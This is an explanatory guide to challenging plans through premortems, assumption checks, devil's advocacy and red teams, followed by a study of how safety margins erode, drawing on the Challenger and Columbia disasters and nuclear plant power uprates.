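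If a team can't think of any observation that would show an assumption to be false, it can ask outsiders to attack the assumption, or hold a *premortem*, in which team members suppose that the plan has failed and write down why. If the team still can't find such an observation, it should treat the assumption as one that could fail without warning and provide a margin or a backup.

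## Running sessions that challenge a plan

People often keep quiet about a flaw even when the person in charge asks for comments. McDermott (2023), writing for the American research organisation MITRE, recalls a class given by Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the premortem. Klein let the audience read the agenda and asked for questions or comments on the plan, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd but had explained it away. Some people also keep quiet to protect their own position. According to McKinsey Quarterly, a team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, when raising a problem can seem disloyal.

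A team can miss a flaw because the people who notice it don't speak up. If each of ten team members independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, and everyone who notices it speaks up, the team has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance of hearing about it, or 65%. If each person who notices it has only a 20% chance of speaking up, the team's chance of hearing about it drops to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.

The four kinds of session in the table make criticism part of the job. The costs are rough.

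| Session | Who takes part | When | Cost | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The project team and one or two outsiders | Once the plan is clear, before launch | 1 to 3 hours | Reasons for failure, with a response and an owner for each |
| Key assumptions check | The authors of a judgement or plan, and an outsider | Early, and again before the final version | 1 to 2 hours | Each assumption, how well supported it is, and what would show it false |
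| Devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry | Two small groups, or one group and a critic | When there is a favourite option but no decision | Half a day to several days | The critique or rival plan, and the assumptions both sides accept |
| Red team | People who are independent of the plan's authors | When there is something definite to attack and time to change it | Weeks or months | Findings with evidence, and the authors' reply to each |

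To see how the sessions differ, imagine a chemical plant plans to replace both of its cooling pumps during a three-day shutdown. A hired pump will do the cooling in the meantime.

### The premortem

EFCOG's 2017 guide, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, gives detailed instructions for a premortem. EFCOG is a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, and the instructions are based on almost eight years of use at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina.

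1. Invite someone from each part of the project, such as engineering, safety and operations. Add one or two "wild cards", experienced people with no direct connection to the project.
2. Have the project manager describe the plan, including the first period of operation. For the pumps, this would include the days after the plant restarts.
3. Announce that the plan has failed completely. EFCOG suggests describing lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street.
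4. Ask everyone to write down why it failed, without talking, for up to 20 minutes. Move on when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing.
5. Go round the table and take one reason from each person at a time until the lists run out. Write each reason where everyone can see it.
6. Let the whole team discuss what to do about each one.
7. Give everyone three stickers to put on the risks that worry them most.

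The silence in step 4 stops the most vocal people from steering everyone else. Taking one reason at a time keeps the first speaker from using up everybody's ideas. In Klein's version, the project manager reads out the first reason, which shows the others that criticism is welcome.

The sticker vote in step 7 can eliminate a risk that few people know about. If only the mechanic knows that the hired pump needs a different hose connection, that risk may get one vote and drop out of the discussion. The facilitator should keep any risk that could cause serious harm until somebody has checked it, however few votes it gets.

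MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018) recommends using the exercise to clarify what success means as well as to find pitfalls. The pump team might discover that the manager would consider it a failure to restart even one day late, while the engineers would accept a week's delay to test the pumps properly.

In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's cases, about a session on software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had been silent until then said that the programs would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it, and the project went on to succeed.

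A three-hour session with a dozen people takes 36 working hours, about one person's week. ANCOR's *The Premortem* (2026), a guide for disability service providers, allows only 60 to 75 minutes and advises testing one specific decision instead of the whole organisation. That much time is enough to collect reasons the decision might fail, but probably too short to work out good responses to 30 of them.

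Users disagree somewhat about when to hold the session. EFCOG prefers to hold it early, because people feel less guilty about naming risks before their colleagues have put much work into the plan. Miller and Rosenblum, who used premortems on American defence strategies, wait until the plan is complete (*Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, 2017). The pump team could reasonably hold its session after it has chosen the pumps, the crew and the dates, but before the plant signs a contract.

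They also disagree about whether to keep a record. EFCOG puts the results into the project's risk register. Miller and Rosenblum worked in a trusted group and wrote nothing down, because opponents inside the government could use a written list of risks against the plan, and a leak could reduce support for it. These are real dangers in politics, but without a record, nobody can check later whether anyone dealt with the risks. A team can reduce the danger by recording each risk and the response to it without saying who raised the risk.

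### The key assumptions check

A premortem starts from failure and works back to its causes. A *key assumptions check* starts from a conclusion and works back to what must be true for it to hold. It comes from intelligence analysis, where the conclusion is typically a judgement about another country or an attacker. *A Tradecraft Primer*, an American government handbook of 2009, describes four steps:

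1. Write the conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every stated and unstated premise that it needs.
3. Ask of each premise why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep the premises the conclusion can't do without, and note what information would undermine each one.

The handbook's example is the 2002 hunt for a sniper around Washington. Many people pictured the sniper as a white man with military experience who acted alone and drove a white van. One of the killers had served in the army, but there were two of them, neither was white, and they drove a blue car. Writing down "white van" as an assumption would have given investigators a reason to ask how good the evidence for it was and to keep looking at other vehicles.

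The pump team might conclude that the plant will stay cool during the shutdown. This assumes that the hired pump can move enough water, that its power supply will survive the work around it, and that the job will finish in three days. The team could mark the pump's capacity as well supported if someone has tested the pump at full flow, and the three-day schedule as unsupported if nobody at the plant has ever changed these pumps. The team then enters each assumption and its rating in the assumption register, with an owner and a signpost.

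This resembles RAND's procedure for finding unstated assumptions, but it is quicker and omits planning for each failure. Its main weakness is that the people who list the premises are usually the ones who overlooked them. An outsider who asks simple questions is therefore more useful here than another expert on the same subject.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In *devil's advocacy*, a person or small group is assigned to attack a proposal. The proposers write down their recommendation and the assumptions and facts behind it. The critics then look for everything wrong with it but don't have to suggest anything better. The proposers revise the proposal, and the exchange continues until both sides can accept the assumptions.

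In *dialectical inquiry*, the second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two groups debate, agree on which assumptions to keep, and write a new recommendation based on those.

A devil's advocate might argue that three days is too short for the pump job and that the hired pump has no backup. A group using dialectical inquiry would assume that the job will take two weeks and that the hired pump will fail. It might then propose replacing one pump at a time, so the other can keep cooling the plant. The rival plan takes longer to write but gives the decision-maker a real alternative. It also resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby want for safety cases.

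### Red teams

A *red team* finds weaknesses in a plan or system by acting as its opponent. It can often demonstrate a weakness that a critic in a meeting could only describe. At the plant, a red team might cut the hired pump's power during a rehearsal and time how long the staff take to restore cooling.

Before the red team starts, the person who commissions it should write down what it may and may not attack, who will receive its report, and when the plan's authors must reply. The team needs access to the plan's details, and its members should not depend on the plan's authors for their next job. Miller led an external red team that reviewed a couple of dozen American military concepts between 2002 and 2007. The team used premortems, among other tools, and Miller and Rosenblum say that both the team and the sponsors always learned something new from them.

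Paul Van Riper, the retired general who introduced Miller to premortems, commanded the opposing side in an American war game called Millennium Challenge 2002. He sank much of the American fleet early on with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Officials replied that they had thousands of people in the field and many other things to test, which was a fair reason to refloat the ships. But the early defeat remained the most useful result, and a victory under the new restrictions was poor evidence that the fleet could survive an opponent like Van Riper.

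### How good the evidence for premortems is

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. This is the source of the claim, made in many guides, that a premortem makes people 30% better at predicting problems. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out, so the extra ones might all have been wrong.

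Klein's 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review* nevertheless described the result as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* has since changed this to a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a different claim. A manager who sees either version in a proposal should discount the claim.

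In a later study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students in five conditions assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, a premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

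Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a fictional email from their university about a security breach. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan for handling the breach had failed, lost more confidence than those who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems affected confidence about equally, though a difference would have been hard to detect with so few people.

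Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. None of these students carried out the plan, so nobody could find out whether their confidence was justified. The rise in confidence after thinking of solutions also calls for caution, because a team may feel reassured by solutions it never uses.

The experiment most relevant to unknown risks is a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative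 and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at finding the serious risks that the real project had missed.

This is good evidence that a premortem can reveal risks that a capable team would otherwise miss. But the 101 people formed only about 20 teams, all working on the same case.

EFCOG's figures are larger but harder to interpret. It reviewed 39 premortems at Savannah River, in which participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that later reached project registers, 74% came from premortems and the rest from element-by-element reviews of the projects. The premortem always came first, so the 74% includes any risks that the review would also have found. About a fifth of the premortem risks were either graded high or outside anyone's control. EFCOG did not report how many of them happened.

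A little evidence about results in the field comes from 52 army cadets who did timed exercises in teams. The teams that held a premortem committed fewer fouls than those using the standard military method, and took no longer to plan. Plans for a field exercise get quick feedback, unlike plans for a power station or a bridge.

A convincing test of premortems would have to be very large when failures are rare. Suppose that 20% of projects fail and that premortems cut this to 15%. Researchers would need about 900 projects with premortems and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Until someone runs such a test, the reasons to use premortems are that they take little time and bring up more risks, some of which the team would probably have missed.

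### Assigned and sincere critics

Researchers have studied devil's advocacy for much longer. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviews 52 studies published since 1969 and finds that case studies of real organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The case studies mostly involved working managers but had no comparison group, so they can't show that the managers would have done worse with another method. The experiments had comparison groups, but mostly used students and left out the effect of leadership.

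Charles Schwenk combined the results of the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy was more effective than an expert's recommendation alone, but found no equally clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) later compared the two methods in 25 groups. Those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) tested middle managers instead of students and found that both methods led to better decisions than seeking consensus.

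A critic who has been assigned the role may be less effective than one who means it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this with a case about how much compensation to award. In her account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants believed they were exchanging arguments with other people, but the researchers had written all the arguments in advance. Two of these supposed people favoured low compensation, as the participants did. In some versions, a third argued for high compensation, and participants were led to believe that this dissenter either was sincere or had been asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's words were the same in both cases, so only that belief differed.

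The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere minority did better than all three.

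*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports similar results from an experiment in which 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members genuinely disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's because the comparisons differ. An assigned critic is better than no critic, and a sincere critic is better than an assigned one. A manager should therefore first look for someone who already doubts the plan, and protect that person from retaliation. If nobody does, the manager can assign the role but should judge the objections by their content, since whether the hired pump has a backup, for example, does not depend on what the critic believes.

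### Intelligence analysts and AI critics

Intelligence agencies teach many structured techniques but have tested few of them. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami examined a well-known one, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. An analyst using it lists rival explanations and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Analysts who had just learned the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final judgements than colleagues who used no set method. Statistically correcting and averaging the analysts' estimates cut their errors by 61%.

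The researchers did not test the key assumptions check, which has a different purpose. But their result shows that a sensible, widely taught procedure can fail to improve judgement, so an agency that relies on such a procedure should compare its analysts' accuracy with and without it.

AI models can now act as the critic. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment in which groups made decisions with advice from one AI system while a language model raised objections. When the model objected to the AI system's advice, there was some evidence that groups became better at judging when to follow that advice. The critic did not add much to their workload.

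Models have improved a great deal since then, so this trial is a poor guide to how good their objections are today. A model costs little and has no career to protect, but people may dismiss its objections as they dismiss those of an assigned critic. If the model helped to write the plan, it may also miss the same flaws when it reviews it. In a premortem, a team can ask the model why the plan might fail after the silent writing, so that its list doesn't influence what people write.

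### How these sessions go wrong

A session changes little once the team has committed to the plan, and the same is true of an assumption register filled in after the decision. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that people facing a deadline also tend to avoid hard truths. Before the session, the facilitator can ask what the team could still change and what each change would require. If nothing can change, the team should describe the meeting as preparation for the shutdown.

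Managers who think a session is unimportant sometimes send junior staff instead. Junior staff often know details that managers don't, such as how long a hose really takes to fit, but they can't postpone a shutdown. ANCOR recommends inviting the people who would be responsible for the consequences. A good session includes both groups, and the silent writing lets junior staff record their reasons before they hear what their managers think.

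Teams can also find problems without changing the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members during a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons, yet few teams revised their plans to simplify their games. Adding a remedy is easier than giving up something the team wants, so the facilitator should ask directly what the team will drop, and give each remaining problem an owner and a date. The Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* also advises reviewing the list every three or four months.

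Challenge sessions can become a formality when an organisation requires them for every plan. The same critic makes the same general objections, the planners give their usual replies, and everyone leaves more confident. Nemeth's results suggest that this could be worse than having no critic, because people may use the objections to practise defending their view. Changing the critic helps, as does holding fewer sessions and keeping them for more important decisions.

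The opposite mistake is to weaken the plan in response to every objection. Miller and Rosenblum warn that participants may use a premortem to water down or delay a strategy in a futile attempt to remove all risk. The decision-maker should be free to reject a finding but should write down why.

### How an outsider can recognise a real challenge

An auditor, regulator or board member usually sees only the paperwork. These checks are harder to fake than a signed attendance sheet:

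- **Ask for the date and for a change, as with an assumption register.** The change might be to the schedule, budget or design. One unchanged plan may simply be a good plan, but ten in a row suggest a ritual.
- **Read the findings for detail.** "Communication may be poor" could apply to any project. "The hired pump has fuel for nine hours, and the night shift has no key to the fuel store" could only come from somebody who had looked.
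- **Look for something embarrassing.** A list with no finding that would trouble the plan's sponsor has probably been through an edit.
- **Ask who set the red team's limits.** Compare its first instructions with its final ones, and its draft report with the published version. If the authors of the plan removed the most dangerous kind of attack, find out why.
- **Pick a finding at random and call its owner.** The owner should know about it and be able to describe what has happened since.
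- **Compare old lists with what later went wrong.** If serious problems keep appearing that were on nobody's list, the organisation needs different people in the room. If they were on the list, it needs to act on its findings.

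## Keeping the margin from being used up

Suppose the chemical plant finishes its pump job with everything the challenge sessions recommended, including a spare pump and a monthly full-flow test. If nothing goes wrong for five years, somebody will ask why the plant still pays for all this, because every budget lists the cost of a safety margin but not the accidents it prevents. Managers may then cut the margin a little at a time, and each cut looks safe because the last one did no harm.

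A run of successes is weak evidence that a margin is too large. The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster in January 1986. A spacecraft with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of completing 24 flights safely. Someone who knew only that record could hardly tell this spacecraft from one a thousand times safer.

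### Rasmussen's model of drift

The best-known model of how margins shrink comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He pictures work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails financially, staff have more work than they will accept, or the work is unsafe. Managers cut costs to move away from the financial boundary, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to move away from the workload boundary. Both tend to bring the work closer to the safety boundary.

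People try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules, and keep the ones that save money or effort. They seldom set out to cross the safety boundary.

Defence in depth makes the boundary of safe operation harder to see. If a worker bypasses one of several safeguards, the others still prevent an accident, so nothing visible happens. Whether the next shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have already done to the remaining safeguards. Rasmussen expects these defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

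Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, and lorries and passengers often exceeded the permitted numbers or weights, which made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved the ferry to a port where it had to dock differently, and they pressed crews to leave quickly. Each decision made sense to the people who took it, but none of them could see how all the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that without the final mistake, another would probably have caused an accident later.

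An auditor can't measure drift just by counting broken rules. Rasmussen points out that workers almost never follow instructions exactly, which is why "working to rule" is an effective form of strike. Investigators can therefore find a violation after nearly any accident, and could have found similar ones in organisations that had no accident.

The evidence for the model comes largely from investigations of disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl. That sample leaves out organisations that drifted towards the boundary and then pulled back, so it can't be used to estimate how often drift ends in an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the model is coherent but not that real organisations behave this way. The Shuttle programme provides a better test because it left unusually detailed records.

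### How damage to Challenger's seals became acceptable

Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each *field joint*, where workers at the launch site connected one segment to the next. The second ring was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty was supposed to shield both from burning gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

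The first warning came in 1977, when engineers put a booster case under pressure and the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of together, which loosened the seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the bending would cause serious problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

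By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent. They reclassified the joint as a part with no dependable backup whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required such a part to survive a single failure, so officials waived this requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still treated the second ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

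Meanwhile the rings were coming back damaged. The table gives the main steps.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a field joint's first ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol predicted at most 0.090 inches in future, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing, so flights continued |
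| January 1985 | Hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints, on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Technicians tested the joints with compressed air to make sure that the putty was not hiding a faulty seal, but the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later came through them. As technicians gradually raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage or leakage at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but considered it more important to find faulty seals.

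The system for tracking problems did not stop the flights either. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed the launch restriction and then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. More senior managers did not know about the restriction. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the problem was marked as closed because of a clerical mistake.

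#### A safety factor of three

NASA officials claimed that the field joints had a safety factor of three, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed in a test. Mulloy gave the commission a similar ratio of about two and a half, since rings had sealed with 0.125 inches missing and the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inches. But his team had earlier justified flights with a margin of under 6%, comparing a predicted erosion of 0.090 inches with a tested 0.095 inches.

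In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected the argument. He asked readers to imagine a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has not fallen down, but it does not have a safety factor of three, because its designers never meant the beam to crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

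NASA based its ratio on the largest damage seen so far, not the largest to be expected, and nobody knew what limited the damage. Feynman saw no reason why the next flight could not produce three times as much. The model that predicted erosion was a curve fitted to experimental data, and some data points lay above or below it by up to a factor of two. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising, even if everything else in the model had been right.

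The April 1985 flight showed that the model was incomplete. Its predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches depended on the assumption that the first ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that because the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should have been suspect for the field joint too. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start, that a low-pressure leak test had missed this, and that the field joints had already passed a stronger test. His answer explained one failure, but it did not establish how much gas a sound ring could withstand.

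Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the Shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule required two sample engines to run for twice the permitted time without a failure. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA limited their use to 1,375 seconds, the shortest running time after which inspectors had found a crack, and this removed the factor of two. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Eventually they counted only a broken blade as a failure. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but doubted that anyone knew this.

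Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA was trying to reach 24 launches a year. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's concern that safety and quality control were being downgraded as pressure for more launches grew.

#### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, when gas got past the first ring in two field joints. Rubber stiffens in the cold. In laboratory tests, Thiokol had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

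On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that far more had leaked on the cold flight, but he could not quantify the danger.

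Thiokol's managers then held a private discussion. They took some reassurance from a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but that test took place at ordinary temperatures. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, continued to object. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol rejoined the call about half an hour after leaving it and recommended a launch. Lund later testified that the engineers had found themselves trying to prove the motor would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready.

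Mulloy had a reasonable complaint. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one the day before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. But the joint would be more than 20 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so the earlier flights could not show that it would seal.

Better use of existing data would have strengthened the engineers' case. That night the managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, whose launch temperatures were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage to field joints on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with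 damage would have been about one in 300.

Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F. A field joint on the right booster leaked, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

### Normalisation of deviance

*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, recounts that the commission mainly blamed poor communication and management at the centre, since managers there knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that most of those involved had followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

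Vaughan called the process *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because none has yet caused an accident. In her account, engineers at Marshall and Thiokol spent years finding unexpected damage, formally recognising it as a risk, analysing it, deciding it was acceptable, and flying again. Each decision became the standard for judging the next case, so no single step looked like a large departure. The warning signs were also mixed with flights that had no damage. On the eve of the launch, Boisjoly's evidence was too weak for an engineering culture that expected numbers.

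Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. In his view, managers who wanted to launch overruled the engineers who objected. The record gives him some support, since not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Ray and his colleague John Miller had objected to the joint in writing between 1977 and 1979. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's managers of a catastrophe with loss of life, and in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the delays with the word "HELP!".

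But Boisjoly also testified that he had been comfortable with flights as long as conditions stayed within earlier experience, which is the kind of reasoning Vaughan describes. Ebeling believed Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted he had not told the right people. Vaughan explains well how the joint stayed in use through years of reviews, while Perrow better explains the evening before the launch. An organisation therefore needs records that show how far it has moved from its original standard, and someone with the power to stop work when it has moved too far.

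NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia. The foam insulation on the Shuttle's external fuel tank was not supposed to come off, and designers had not built the orbiter to withstand foam strikes. Yet the accident board found that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. Managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece dented part of a booster, and NASA flew again before finding a solution. On 16 January 2003 foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

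### Methods for protecting a margin

Rasmussen thinks making the margin bigger is unlikely to work for long, because people adapt to the extra room, as drivers do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns work only while the pressure continues. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Organisations can do much of this with ordinary records.

#### An owner and a release schedule

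One named person should own each important margin and record how much is left. Anyone who wants to use some of it should have to ask the owner, whose bonus or deadline should not depend on the answer. Mulloy was responsible for getting the boosters ready and also decided whether to waive the restriction on launching them, so he was checking his own decisions.

Some margins are meant to be used up. A spacecraft almost always becomes heavier during its design, as engineers discover brackets and cables they had left out, so a project starts with spare mass and releases it as the estimates improve. The design rules of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center have set a mass margin of roughly 30% in the earliest studies, falling in steps to about 15% by the end of detailed design. If a rocket can lift 1,000 kilograms and the margin is a percentage of the estimated mass, the estimate can be at most about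 770 kilograms in the earliest studies and about 870 at the end of detailed design. A team whose first estimate is 850 kilograms has a margin of only 18% and should remove an instrument while that is still easy to do.

A release schedule works only for margin that covers uncertainty which shrinks as the work proceeds. The safety factor on a part in service covers loads and faults that may appear at any time, so nobody should release it just because a project has reached a certain date. The record should list these two kinds of margin separately, or a manager may use up strength that the structure still needs to make a late design change.

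#### Waivers that expire

A waiver allows a team to depart from a rule. If it has no end date, it effectively becomes a new rule that nobody has examined properly. For the chemical plant, a waiver might look like this:

- **Departure:** the standby pump will miss its full-flow test in May.
- **Reason:** the test line is leaking.
- **Added risk:** a hidden fault could go unnoticed for two months instead of one.
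- **Temporary protection:** an operator starts the pump every week.
- **Expiry:** 15 June, when the plant must test the pump or shut down.
- **Renewal:** once only, by a manager above the one who signed, and only with new evidence.

The plant should also count its open waivers, because several small departures can disable several safeguards at once.

If a team keeps needing the same waiver, its managers should either fix the problem or propose a permanent change to the rule and defend it openly. On the Shuttle, each waiver of the launch restriction covered one flight, but the next followed almost automatically, so expiry would have achieved little without a limit on renewals.

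#### Charts and unexplained anomalies

A trend chart should show every flight, test or month of operation, including those without problems, along with a line for what the original designers expected. For the O-rings, that line would have stayed at zero erosion however much damage later reviews accepted. Analysts should also plot the damage against anything that might plausibly affect it. For the O-rings, this would have included temperature and leak-test pressure, and a chart of either would have shown a pattern before the accident.

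An anomaly should count as lost margin until somebody explains it. Suppose the plant's standby pump normally runs at 60°C and its bearings fail at 120°C. If the pump reaches 80°C one day and nobody knows why, the operators should not assume they still have 40 degrees to spare, because the same cause might add 60 degrees next time. They should treat the pump as unavailable and hire another until a mechanic finds the cause.

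Before accepting a plausible explanation for a fault, a mechanic should use it to predict something nobody has checked yet, such as a blocked oil line, and then look. Thiokol's erosion model failed this kind of test in 1985, when actual erosion was nearly twice the predicted maximum.

Applying this rule to every minor defect would stop an organisation from operating anything, but the rule is justified for parts whose failure could kill people and that have no independent backup. NASA already had a list of such parts, and from 1982 it included the field joints as parts without a dependable backup.

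### When a smaller margin is justified

Some margins are too large, and keeping them wastes money that could buy more safety elsewhere. Rasmussen adds that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin, which is likely to shrink unpredictably under pressure. Workers who consider a limit absurd will find ways round it, and they may then ignore a limit that matters.

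Some reductions in margin are justified, as nuclear power plants show. American safety analysts used to assume that a reactor was running at 2% above its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring that power. Manufacturers then developed more accurate meters for the water flowing to the reactor or its steam generators. An owner who can show that the measurement error is now only 0.4% can ask regulators for permission to produce 1.6% more power. The analysis still covers the same maximum power, so the owner gives up only part of the allowance for an error that engineers have measured and reduced.

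Larger power increases depend on more assumptions. In 2002 the owner of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois raised the power of one reactor by nearly 18%, with regulators' approval. Within months the steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water from the steam, had cracked because the faster flow of steam made it vibrate. The dryer was not a safety system, but loose pieces could have damaged other equipment. The engineers had checked the margins they knew about, which did not include the dryer's ability to withstand this vibration.

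A manager or auditor can separate a justified reduction from drift with three questions:

1. Did somebody write down the reason, or at least the evidence that would justify a reduction, before there was pressure to make it?
2. Does the reduction rest on new knowledge of how the failure happens?
3. Has someone who gains nothing from the reduction checked it?

The better flow meters pass this test because regulators set out in advance what a plant had to show, the plant measured the error that the margin covered, and the regulators, who earn nothing from the extra electricity, reviewed the result. Independent checks of the meters still matter. In 2003 the operator of two other Illinois plants found that inaccurate readings from meters of this kind had let reactors run slightly above their licensed power.

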